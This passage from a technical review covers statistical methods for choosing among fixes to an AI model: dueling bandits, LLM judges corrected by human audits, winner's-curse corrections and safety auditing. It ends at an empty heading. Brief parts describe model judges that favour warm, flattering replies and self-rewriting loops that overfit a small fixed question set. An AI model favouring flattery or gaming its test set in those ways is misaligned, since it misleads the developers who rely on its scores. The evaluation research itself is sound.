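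However, the guarantee begins only when T is large enough for the first round to remove all the lopsided pairs, and the T required still depends on κ. With 16 settings and δ = 0.05, the condition in the proof requires more than a million comparisons, even if the best setting beats the worst only 73% of the time. The theorem describes how the required number of comparisons grows, but guarantees nothing at 1,600. In the experiments, though, MR-LPF had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on all the test functions and on restaurant preferences derived from Yelp ratings.

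### What these guarantees assume

All three bounds assume that the developer knows the link function. *Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the link is known, repeated comparisons of one pair can measure the difference in utility. Under a logistic link, a win rate of 73% means a difference of 1. But if judges click at random 10% of the time, even a far worse setting wins 5% of its comparisons, and the estimated difference is only 2.9. The order of that pair is still right, but the error in the difference also affects the estimates for settings that nobody has judged.

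The second assumption is that utility varies smoothly, matching a known kernel and staying within a known complexity limit. If utility changes more abruptly than this, the confidence intervals are too narrow, and the algorithm may drop the best setting because nearby settings were judged poor. A developer can guard against this by judging a few settings with low predicted utility and comparing the results with the predictions.

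The bounds also assume that all judges share one utility. In the earlier example, a single fitted utility would rank prompt X first because it won 52% of comparisons, even though it seriously harmed 15% of users. More comparisons would narrow the intervals but leave X ranked first.

### Predicting scores from earlier models

Sixteen unrelated system prompts have no strength to vary, but they may still succeed and fail on similar prompts. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, use such patterns in a method called PULSE. It starts with a table of pass-or-fail scores, with a row for each earlier model and a column for each prompt. It gives every model i a short list of numbers uᵢ and every prompt j a list vⱼ, and predicts that the model passes with probability

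1/(1 + exp(−uᵢ·vⱼ)).

This is a low-rank model, meaning that it approximates the whole table using a few numbers for each row and column. For a new candidate, PULSE keeps the prompts' numbers fixed and fits only the candidate's numbers to the scores collected so far.

The predictions can be wrong, so PULSE corrects them. Suppose a fix has been judged on 20 of 100 prompts and passed 12, and the model predicts 56 passes on the other 80. The developer then judges the fix on 20 of those 80, drawn at random. The model predicted 14 passes on them, but the fix passes only 12. A shortfall of 2 in 20 suggests a shortfall of 8 in 80, so the estimated pass rate is (12 + 56 − 8)/100 = 60%. On average over the random draw, the correction removes the whole error, however bad the predictions are. PULSE averages such estimates over successive batches and uses them in UCB-E, the rule of always judging the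 candidate with the highest optimistic score.

Good predictions make the estimate more precise. PULSE multiplies each prediction by a weight between 0 and 1. At the best weight, the variance of a newly drawn score is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and 0.7 removes about half.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores of 4,400 language models. They fitted the prompts' parameters on the older half of the models, then searched for the best model in the newer half. To find that model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E without predictions. Treating uncorrected predictions as real scores did worst in every test.

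These were correct-or-incorrect benchmark scores, with a total budget of 540,800 calls. A developer with 1,600 human judgments would first need a large table of earlier verdicts on the same prompts. Human verdicts on the same output also vary between judges, which limits how well any method can predict them.

Predictions from a table of past models are most likely to be wrong when the new intervention works differently from earlier ones. Suppose earlier fixes passed 90% of factual prompts and 30% of emotional ones, with equal numbers of each. For another such fix, using accurate predictions at full weight would cut the variance of a score by 38%. But suppose the new intervention is a steering vector that passes 60% of both. If PULSE predicted the old pattern at full weight, the variance would rise by 38%, and the developer would need 38% more judgments for the same precision.

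Fitting the candidate's own numbers to its first scores should correct some of this, but not if the candidate's failures depend on something that didn't affect the earlier models, such as conversation length. PULSE's rule for setting the weight can also miss the problem, because it relies on the average of past corrections, and in this example the errors on factual and emotional prompts cancel out. A developer can check by comparing predicted and actual verdicts separately for each type of prompt, and set the weight to zero for a candidate whose pattern doesn't match.

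## How far can model judges stand in for people?

A verdict from a model judge can cost a cent or less, so a developer could afford thousands on every fix. But if the judge's bias toward the worse fix is larger than the true gap between the fixes, more verdicts make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose people would pass 60% of fix A's outputs and 50% of fix B's, while a model judge biased toward B's warm, detailed style passes 65% of A's and 70% of B's. B is ahead about 78% of the time after 100 model verdicts on each fix, and 99% of the time after 1,000.

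Analyzing the model's verdicts more cleverly can't solve this problem. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*. (They published the paper in January and heavily revised it in November as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. Both versions contain this proof.) The model judge passes half of the outputs of each of two fixes. In one scenario, people score the first fix's outputs 1.0 when the model passes them and 0.2 when it doesn't, averaging 0.6. They score the second fix's outputs 0.8 and 0, averaging 0.4. In the other scenario, the two fixes' scores are swapped. The model's verdicts look the same in both scenarios, so any rule that uses only those verdicts picks the wrong fix at least half the time in one of them.

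### Correcting the model with human audits

The developer therefore needs some human audits, which are human judgments of outputs that the model judge has already scored. Let F be the model's score for an output and Y the human verdict, both between 0 and 1. Let π be the probability with which the developer audits that output, and let A be 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. For N outputs of one fix, the corrected estimate is

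(1/N)·Σ [F + (A/π)·(Y − F)].

The first term averages the model's scores over all the outputs. The second adds the average human-minus-model difference on the audited outputs, with each difference weighted by the inverse of its audit probability. This estimator is a form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

For example, suppose the model judge scores 1,000 of B's outputs and passes 700, and people audit each output with probability 10%. In the resulting 100 audits, people fail 22 outputs that the model passed and pass 2 that it failed. Each disagreement counts ten times because each output had a one-in-ten chance of being audited. The correction is therefore 10 × (2 − 22)/1,000 = −0.20, which lowers the estimated pass rate from 70% to 50%.

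The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. A equals 1 with probability π, so A/π averages 1, and the expected value of the bracket is F + (Y − F) = Y. For this to hold, the decision to audit can depend on the human verdict only through what the developer already knows, such as the prompt, the model's score and earlier audits. The developer must also record π for every output.

The variance follows from the same formula. For a given output, A/π has variance (1 − π)/π, so the corrected score varies around Y with variance (1/π − 1)·(Y − F)². Adding the variation of Y between outputs gives

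variance of the estimate = (1/N)·(Var(Y) + E[(1/π − 1)·(Y − F)²]).

The second term is the penalty for leaving some outputs unaudited. It is zero if the model always agrees with people. For pass-or-fail verdicts, (Y − F)² is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 otherwise, so its average is the model's error rate.

In the example, that error rate is 24% for B. Suppose it is 11% for A. With 1,000 model scores and about 100 audits of each fix, the corrected estimates rank the two fixes in the wrong order about 5% of the time. With 100 human verdicts on each and no model judge, the ranking is wrong 8% of the time.

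Auditing exactly 100 randomly chosen outputs, instead of deciding at random whether to audit each one, lowers the 5% to about 4% because a constant bias then adds no noise. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows this by subtracting the square of the bias from the error rate.

### Where the audits should go

Suppose a fifth of the prompts are emotional and the rest are factual. If the model judge wrongly passes 40% of the replies to emotional prompts and 2.5% of the replies to factual ones, and makes no other mistakes, its pass rate is 10 percentage points too high.

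A group of outputs with error rate g and audit rate π adds variance in proportion to g/π. Each extra audit in that group lowers the variance by an amount proportional to g/π². At the best split, an extra audit lowers the variance equally in every group, since otherwise the developer could lower it further by moving audits between groups. The best audit rate is therefore proportional to √g. This is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published a rule of this kind for surveys in 1934.

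Since √0.4 is four times √0.025, a developer who can audit a tenth of all outputs should audit emotional replies at four times the rate of factual ones, which means auditing 25% of the emotional replies and 6.25% of the factual ones. This takes 36% fewer audits than random auditing would need for the same precision. The reduction is larger when the errors are more concentrated. Ao and colleagues show that if the judge errs only in one small, recognizable group, the variance from the correction can be up to about 1/ρ times as large when a share ρ of outputs is audited at random as when the same number of audits is targeted.

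The correction depends on how the audited replies are weighted. Under this plan, half of them answer emotional prompts, so the plain average of the human-minus-model differences is −21 points instead of −10. Counting each emotional audit 4 times and each factual one 16 times brings the average back to −10. If the developer audited only the emotional replies, even the weighted estimate would be 2 points too high, because the audit would miss the model's errors on factual prompts.

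Averaging audited scores without weighting them can reverse a ranking. In an example from the November version of Ao and colleagues' paper, people audit every output that the model scores above 0.5 and a tenth of the rest. They agree with the model's scores for the first fix. For the second, they give full marks to outputs the model scored low and low marks to outputs it scored high. The second fix has the higher true average, 0.625 against 0.50, but the unweighted averages of the audited scores approach 0.32 for the second fix and 0.70 for the first.

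The developer should also set a minimum audit rate for every kind of output. Without one, the judge's errors in a seemingly safe group could go undiscovered. A minimum also limits how heavily a single audit can count.

### Searching for the best candidate with audits

Ao and colleagues combine the corrected estimate with LUCB, the rule that keeps judging the leader and its closest challenger. Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, repeats these steps:

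1. Find the leader and the challenger, using the corrected averages and their confidence intervals.
2. Draw a new output from each, and have the model judge score both.
3. Choose an audit probability for each output based on its prompt and score, record it, and audit with that probability.
4. Update the averages and intervals, and stop if the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others.

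The intervals are confidence sequences, and the chance of choosing the wrong candidate is at most δ. The November version also evaluates every candidate in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which guarantees that the algorithm eventually stops if there is a single best candidate.

In the January version's simulations, four candidates had true qualities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and an audit cost 20 times as much as a model score. Choosing a candidate cost 809 units on average with Neyman allocation, about half the 1,552 units it cost when every output had a 10% chance of an audit.

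These figures are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. A total of 809 units covers at most about 400 model scores for each of the two leading candidates. With 400 scores, the formula in the January version gives an interval that extends at least 0.11 on either side, so the stated stopping rule could hardly have certified a lead of 0.1. The paper also reports that selection without audits never found the best candidate, but the simulated bias was the same for all four candidates and shouldn't have changed their order.

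In the November version, however, PP-LUCB did not stop within 2,000 rounds in any of 1,000 simulated runs with true qualities of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. Its choices improved, as average simple regret fell from 0.069 after 100 rounds to 0.013 after 2,000. But the intervals were still about 11 units wide on average, even though quality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

They are so wide because one audit can count 20 times at the minimum audit rate of 5%, and the formula allows for corrections of that size at every step. With these settings, certifying a lead of 0.05 would take about 20 million model scores for each of the two leaders. A developer with a fixed budget can still use the corrected averages to choose a fix, but shouldn't expect this guarantee.

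### When one human answer checks several candidates

Some human work can be reused. If a person establishes whether a user's claim is true, that answer can help check how all 16 fixes responded to it. In the November version, Ao and colleagues show that sharing such reference answers between two candidates can cut the total cost by up to half, and that the saving is largest when the reference is expensive compared with running the candidates.

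They also tested the idea on 385 questions to a bank, which four combinations of model and prompt had sorted into 77 categories. One human label for a question checks all four answers. They aimed to find, with 95% confidence, a combination within one percentage point of the best. Labeling random questions took 222 labels on average. Labeling only the 47 questions on which the answers differed took 28, and choosing adaptively among those took 24.

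Skipping the questions on which all four combinations give the same answer doesn't cause bias here, because labeling those answers can't change the differences between the combinations' accuracies. But two replies in ordinary prose are almost never identical, and a verdict on the tone of one reply doesn't apply to another.

Ao and colleagues also present an algorithm that decides which candidates to run together and when to obtain a reference. It must start with a complete list of possible probability models that includes the correct one. When some success probabilities in the simulated data were shifted by 0.025, so that no model on the list was exactly right, the algorithm chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs.

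### How many human judgments can a model judge save?

A poor model judge can add more noise than it removes, so the developer should weight its scores as PULSE weights its predictions. With unlimited free model scores, random audits and the best weight, the variance is again multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the model's scores and the human verdicts:

| Correlation ρ | ρ² | Human verdicts that 100 audits are worth |
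|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 133 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 167 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 526 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a model judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. In its simulations, which had a limited number of model scores, each audit was then worth about 1.5 human verdicts.

Model judges often agree only weakly with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used 5,360 comparisons in which a model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the standard weighted correction barely improved on using human labels alone. A version that first learned where the model usually agrees with people, and relied on the model mainly there, did clearly better.

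In their November version, Ao and colleagues also tested using model scores to decide which human choices to collect next, based on recorded choices between six models' answers. The scores reduced the total cost by 3%, from 1,133 to 1,098 units. Neyman allocation with the same scores cost 1,539 units. It is designed to estimate every comparison precisely, including those that no longer matter for choosing the best model.

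Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction based on random audits can save more than half of the human labels. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the judge passes a model's answer if it matches its own. The judge's verdict is then wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. If the judge and the model are each right with probability p, the highest possible ρ² is 1 − 1/(2p), so 100 audits are worth at most 200p human verdicts, or 180 at 90% accuracy.

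Targeted audits can exceed this limit. In the formula's best case, the judge never passes a wrong answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, this judge fails 20% of the model's answers, half of them wrongly. With 100 audits, all on failed answers, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of 1 percentage point, compared with 3 points for 100 random human verdicts. Matching the audits' precision would take 900 random verdicts. However, the developer would first have to know that the judge's passes are reliable, and checking this takes audits too.

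The limit also doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the candidates. A developer can sometimes create one by giving the judge information the candidates lack, such as the correct answer to a question where the user pushes back.

A developer choosing among fixes needs a judge that predicts the differences in how people would score them. A model judge may agree with people mainly because both give lower scores on difficult prompts. If the developer tests every fix on the same prompts, that shared pattern cancels out of the comparison, and the remaining correlation between the judge's scores and people's may be much lower.

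Estimating how often a model judge agrees with people also takes human labels. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed and compare seven ways of choosing which outputs to label. The best method made the estimate up to 41% more precise than random selection did.

### More calls and more judges

A model judge can score the same output differently each time. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among many outputs. If the variance σᵢ² of each output's scores is known, their rule makes the next call on the output with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of calls it has had so far. Each output then gets calls in proportion to its variance. If the variances are unknown, the method first estimates them from a few calls per output, then applies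 the same rule with cautiously high estimates. In experiments on ratings of chatbot replies, it reached the same worst-case error with almost half the calls that the closest practical alternatives needed.

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices and noise levels. They weight each judge's score by the inverse of its variance. For a single output, the judge with the lowest product of price and variance is the best value. For example, a judge that costs 1 cent with a variance of 0.04 (product 0.04) is better value than one that costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.01 (product 0.05).

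Both methods assume that a judge's errors average to zero, so they estimate the score the judges would give after unlimited calls. That score can still differ from the human verdict if the judges overrate flattery.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of outputs and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is wrong on about 10%. If they are all wrong on the same outputs, the majority verdict is still wrong on 20%.

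In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that model judges' mistakes overlap heavily. They compared three language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The judges applied rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other outputs that people had already rated. Where Jev was confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

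Some of these "errors" may come from noisy human ratings or from instructions that only the human raters had. But on all seven collections with graded scales, the model judges agreed more with one another than with people. A developer who audits only the outputs on which model judges disagree would miss the mistakes the judges share.

### Longer answers, first answers and fields of several

When model judges compare outputs in pairs, developers often try to estimate their bias within the ranking model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms:

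P(judge prefers the first-shown answer a to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θₐ − θᵦ + c·(xₐ − xᵦ) + κ))).

Here θ is an answer's latent utility, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's preference for elaborate answers, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

The developer can estimate κ by showing pairs in both orders, but can't estimate c from comparisons alone. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one as often as a utility difference of 0.4 would predict. The elaborate answer may be better by 0.4 with c = 0, or worse by 0.1 with c = 0.5. Adding any amount to the utility of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves the predictions unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

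Software still returns an estimate because its prior includes the assumption that elaborate answers are no better than terse ones on average. Xu and colleagues tested this on factual answers built from true and false statements, where the assumption held by design. They measured the share of the five best answers, out of 30, that were found. The correction raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five competent but biased judges, made no difference for the most capable judges, and lowered it from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias.

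The correction becomes harmful when the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. An honest reply may need more explanation than a flattering one, so the correction could penalize fixes that work.

The developer can use a few trusted human labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking. The developer can also show the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so any preference between them measures c directly.

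Model judges also do worse when they have to pick the best of several outputs. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records and reports from AI research agents and planted a single fault in a copy of each. The best judges scored the original above the faulty copy in 46% of cases for reasoning faults, 55% for tool-use faults and 48% for report faults. Equal scores counted as failures, so these results are not necessarily worse than guessing. The judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the strongest current models.

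Accuracy fell further when a judge had to score the original above four to seven faulty versions, especially for long records of an agent's work. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the judge fails if even one faulty version scores as high as the original. Judging one step or passage at a time helped considerably. Doing this with a rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on reasoning faults from 24% to 55%.

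### When the audits are choices or ratings

The correction works the same way when people choose between two outputs, because a choice is also a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose a model judge prefers fix F to fix G on 58% of 1,000 prompts. People audit 100 of these prompts at random. They prefer G on 20 where the model preferred F, and F on 8 where it preferred G. The correction is (8 − 20)/100, or −12 points, which lowers F's estimated win probability to 46% and puts G ahead.

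The model disagrees with people so often that including its choices at full weight adds no precision. The standard error is then 5.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human choices alone. With the best weight, about 0.47, the standard error falls to 4.5.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the correction to whole rankings in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method, PP-Rank, totals each candidate's wins in the model judge's predicted choices for every pair on a large set of prompts. It then corrects these totals using the human choices, weighting each by the inverse of the probability that the developer would choose that pair for people to judge, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the corrected totals. The result therefore doesn't depend on which pairs people judged most often, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

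PP-Rank estimates a separate weight for the model judge on each pair. With enough data, its ranking is never less precise than one based on human choices alone. In simulations, PP-Rank reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. Its guarantee holds for large samples and for a single analysis at a time chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover repeated checks. Sargent and colleagues also prove that as long as the judge is imperfect, the developer must keep assigning some human comparisons at random.

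For ratings, the developer can correct the share of outputs at or above each category. After giving each category a score, the developer can then calculate a corrected average from these shares. With few audits, the corrected shares can be inconsistent. For example, the estimated share of "good" replies may exceed the estimated share that are at least "acceptable".

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct. If the auditors enjoy flattery, as the participants in Naveed and Fain's study seemed to, the corrections will shift an accurate model judge's verdicts toward the flattering fix. For claims that can be checked, the developer should give auditors the correct answer before they read the reply.

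## How much can the selected candidate be trusted?

Suppose 50 fixes each satisfy judges exactly 80% of the time, and a developer collects 100 judgments of each. The measured pass rates scatter around 80% with a standard error of 4 points, and the highest is about 89% on average, even though that fix's true pass rate is still 80%. This effect is called the winner's curse. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favors lucky candidates, so the winner's score tends to overstate its quality.

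Real differences between the candidates reduce the overstatement. Suppose their true qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each average has a standard error of e. By a formula that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply to systems that rewrite themselves,

expected overstatement = κ·e²/√(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. It is 1.77 for 16 candidates and 2.25 for 50. With 50 candidates and a standard error of 4 points, the overstatement is 9 points if all are equally good and 6.4 points if s is also 4.

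Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 withheld questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Public leaderboards have a milder form of the problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and estimates that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

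### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to judge the winner again on new prompts and report only the new result. Luck in the first set of judgments doesn't carry over to the second, so the new average is unbiased.

Shrinkage needs no new judgments. It moves every candidate's average toward the average of the whole field:

corrected score = w·(own average) + (1 − w)·(field average), where w = s²/(s² + e²).

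The developer estimates s from how much the averages vary beyond what their standard errors explain. If all 50 fixes are equally good, the standard errors explain almost all of the variation, so w is close to zero and the winner's 89% shrinks to about 80%.

Shrinkage can underestimate a candidate that really is exceptional. If 49 fixes pass 80% of the time and one passes 95%, the shrunken estimate for the best one is about 87%. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) explains that the usual form of shrinkage removes the bias from picking the top candidate when true qualities follow a normal distribution, but not in general. In the paper's simulations, based on economic mobility in American neighborhoods, shrinkage reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

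Andrews and colleagues instead correct the winner's confidence interval. With 50 equally good fixes, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contains the true pass rate only 28% of the time. Their conditional method uses the runner-up's score. If the runner-up scored 88%, the winner must have scored higher, so the method uses only the part of the winner's bell curve above 88%. The corrected estimate is the true pass rate at which a score above 88% is equally likely to fall above or below the observed 89%. With a standard error of 4 points, that is 79%. If the runner-up had scored 85%, the estimate would be 88%, because a larger lead is less likely to be luck.

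Near ties can make the conditional interval very wide. For a winner at 89% and a runner-up at 88%, the 95% intervals are:

| Interval | How it allows for selection | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | it doesn't | 81% to 97% |
| Conditional | uses only the scores with which this fix could have won | 30% to 95% |
| Projection | is wide enough to cover all 50 fixes at once | 76% to 100% |
| Hybrid | combines the conditional and projection methods | 73% to 95% |

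If the runner-up had scored 80%, the conditional interval would run from 80% to 97%, almost the same as the ordinary one. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives an intuition for why the runner-up's score matters. At the 5% level, the conditional test typically counts the best result as significant only if its p-value is less than 5% of the next smallest p-value.

The conditional interval contains the winner's true value 95% of the time, whichever candidate wins. The projection and hybrid intervals contain it in 95% of all searches, but they can miss more often when a poor candidate wins by luck. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) offers another method, which also gives fairly narrow intervals for candidates that nearly won.

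*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared such corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected averages of all the data worked best for choosing a candidate, as opposed to estimating its quality. For pass-or-fail outcomes in small samples, the hybrid intervals and those from fresh data contained the true value less often than the intended 95% of the time. An interval based on empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, stayed close to that rate.

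### How many judgments to hold back

Saving judgments for the selected fix leaves the developer fewer for choosing it. The next table again uses the spread-out field of 16 fixes, where one rival is 10 points behind the best, and the crowded field, where all fifteen rivals are. The developer divides the unsaved judgments equally among the fixes, then uses the saved ones on the selected fix.

| Held back from 1,600 | Judgments of each fix before the choice | Wrong choice, spread-out field | Wrong choice, crowded field | 95% margin of error for the finalist |
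|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8% | 40% | no fresh estimate |
| 100 | 94 | 8% | 43% | 9.6 points |
| 300 | 81 | 10% | 47% | 5.5 points |
| 800 | 50 | 16% | 61% | 3.4 points |

A wrong choice in the crowded field lowers quality by 10 points. Holding back 300 judgments therefore raises the average loss from 4.0 points to 4.7, a modest increase in exchange for a trustworthy estimate. Holding back half the budget raises the loss to 6.1. A developer who will ship the winner regardless of its score should not hold back any judgments.

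To find out whether the finalist beats the current system, the developer should spend the saved judgments comparing the two. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the average bias from a measured improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tested choosing a rewrite on half the questions and keeping it only if it beat the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement. A confirmation sample makes the reported score more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice.

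Sequential halving already reduces the curse because its last round collects 200 new judgments of each of the two finalists. If the finalists are equally good and pass about half the time, the winner's score in that round is only about 2 points too high on average. With uniform allocation over 16 such fixes, the winner's score would be nearly 9 points too high.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the selection procedure itself. The method freezes a shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the candidates. The average over many splits estimates the quality of a randomized choice from the shortlist, not the quality of any particular winner.

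### Best and safe enough

The best of 16 fixes can still be too dangerous to ship. Suppose the developer sees no serious failure in n independent judgments. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. So after 100 judgments with no serious failure, the true rate could still be about 3%.

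Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean judgments for one fix chosen in advance. If the developer tests 50 fixes and wants to ship any that pass, the simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 50. Each fix then needs about 690 clean judgments, or 34,500 in total. Choosing one finalist on other grounds and testing only that one on fresh prompts takes far fewer judgments.

Even a good fix can fail this test. A fix with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of at least one serious failure in 300 judgments. A test that allows one failure needs about 470 judgments, and the same fix would pass it about three quarters of the time. The developer has to choose this plan beforehand, because adding judgments after seeing a failure raises the error rate.

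Preference judgments are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose fix A gives severely harmful advice in 1% of conversations and fix B in 0.1%. Judges always reject the harmful reply, but when neither reply is harmful, they prefer A 60% of the time. A still wins about 59.4% of all comparisons, and eliminating its harmful replies would raise that by only about 0.6 percentage points. There is also a 37% chance that 100 comparisons would include no harmful reply from A. The developer should therefore ask about serious failures separately and test more prompts that are likely to cause them.

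### Choosing only among certified candidates

Learn-then-Test separates the safety requirement from the choice of the best candidate. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents it as a method for choosing settings such as a language model's sampling temperature or the threshold of a safety filter. Ordinary tuning picks the setting with the lowest measured risk, but that measurement may be low only by chance.

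The developer first sets a risk limit and chooses a list of candidates. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its true risk exceeds the limit. The method calculates a p-value from the judgments, corrects for the number of candidates, and certifies each candidate whose null hypothesis it rejects. With a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that no certified candidate's true risk exceeds the limit. Because this guarantee covers the whole certified set, the developer can pick the certified candidate that judges like best.

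For the 16 fixes and a limit of 1%, the simplest correction requires about 574 clean judgments of each, or nearly 9,200 in total. Another method needs fewer judgments. It tests the fixes in a fixed order, each at the full 5% error rate, and stops when one fails. It can certify an unsafe fix only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer could spend 400 judgments on ranking the fixes, then test up to four of them with 299 fresh judgments each. However, one unlucky failure by the first fix ends the procedure with nothing certified.

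### Keeping live users near a baseline

When the judges are a product's own users, the experiment can harm them before it finds a winner. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) limits this harm by comparing what users see with a trusted baseline, such as the current system. Each option's score is its probability of beating the best option available, so the best option scores 0.5. At every point in the experiment, the scores of the better option in each pair so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the total the baseline would have scored.

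The algorithm keeps a running safety budget. Suppose the baseline's score is 0.40 and α is 0.05, so the required score is 0.38 per round. The algorithm is considering two experimental replies, but can guarantee only that they trail the best by at most 0.6 units of latent utility on average. It credits the pair with 0.5 − 0.6/4 = 0.35, so it needs 0.03 from the budget to show them. If the budget holds less than that, it shows the baseline's reply instead, which adds at least 0.02 to the budget. Two such rounds add enough to cover the experimental pair.

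In these safe rounds, the algorithm pairs the baseline with an option whose quality is still uncertain, because comparing the baseline with itself would be harmless but provide no new information. Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every round and the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long the experiment runs.

They tested two versions on simulated preferences over 10,000 rounds:

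| | Utility linear in known features | More general utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of the baseline's score | 95% | 98% |
| Lowest average share, ordinary algorithm | 84% | 86% |
| Lowest average share, conservative algorithm | 99% | 101% |
| Cumulative regret compared with the ordinary algorithm | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

The ordinary algorithms violated the constraint for roughly the first 100 to 190 rounds. The conservative ones never violated it, but these runs used settings tuned outside the range the proofs cover. The proofs also assume the Bradley-Terry model and known limits on the baseline's score. The larger weakness for safety is that the constraint counts only the better reply in each pair, so a user could still see a harmful reply next to an acceptable one.

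### Searching for groups that fail

A fix can have a low average failure rate and still usually fail on a particular group of prompts. An auditor looking for such groups will choose new prompts based on the last few failures, which invalidates an ordinary statistical test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes, which keep the test valid when prompts are chosen this way.

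The auditor tests whether the system meets a required pass rate in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of prompts. Suppose the required rate is 90% and the auditor bets that one chosen group passes only 70% of the time. The evidence against the system starts at 1. Each failure in that group multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. If every group meets the required rate, the expected factor is at most 1 whichever group the auditor chooses, so the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chosen group's true pass rate is 70%, reaching 20 takes about 20 judgments on average.

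Certifying that a system has passed is harder. A second e-process tests the claim that the auditor will find a failing group within a budget of m judgments. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully reject this claim before judgment m. Passing shows only that this auditor found no failing group. It supports a broader claim of safety only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists.

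In simulations based on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, an auditor given the failing group in advance could expose the failure in 15 to 25 judgments. Adaptive auditors without this information detected failures more often than fixed sampling plans, which often passed systems with a failing group.

The researchers also audited a tool that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories, yet it sampled most often from those with the lowest agreement.

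### When the judges share a mistake

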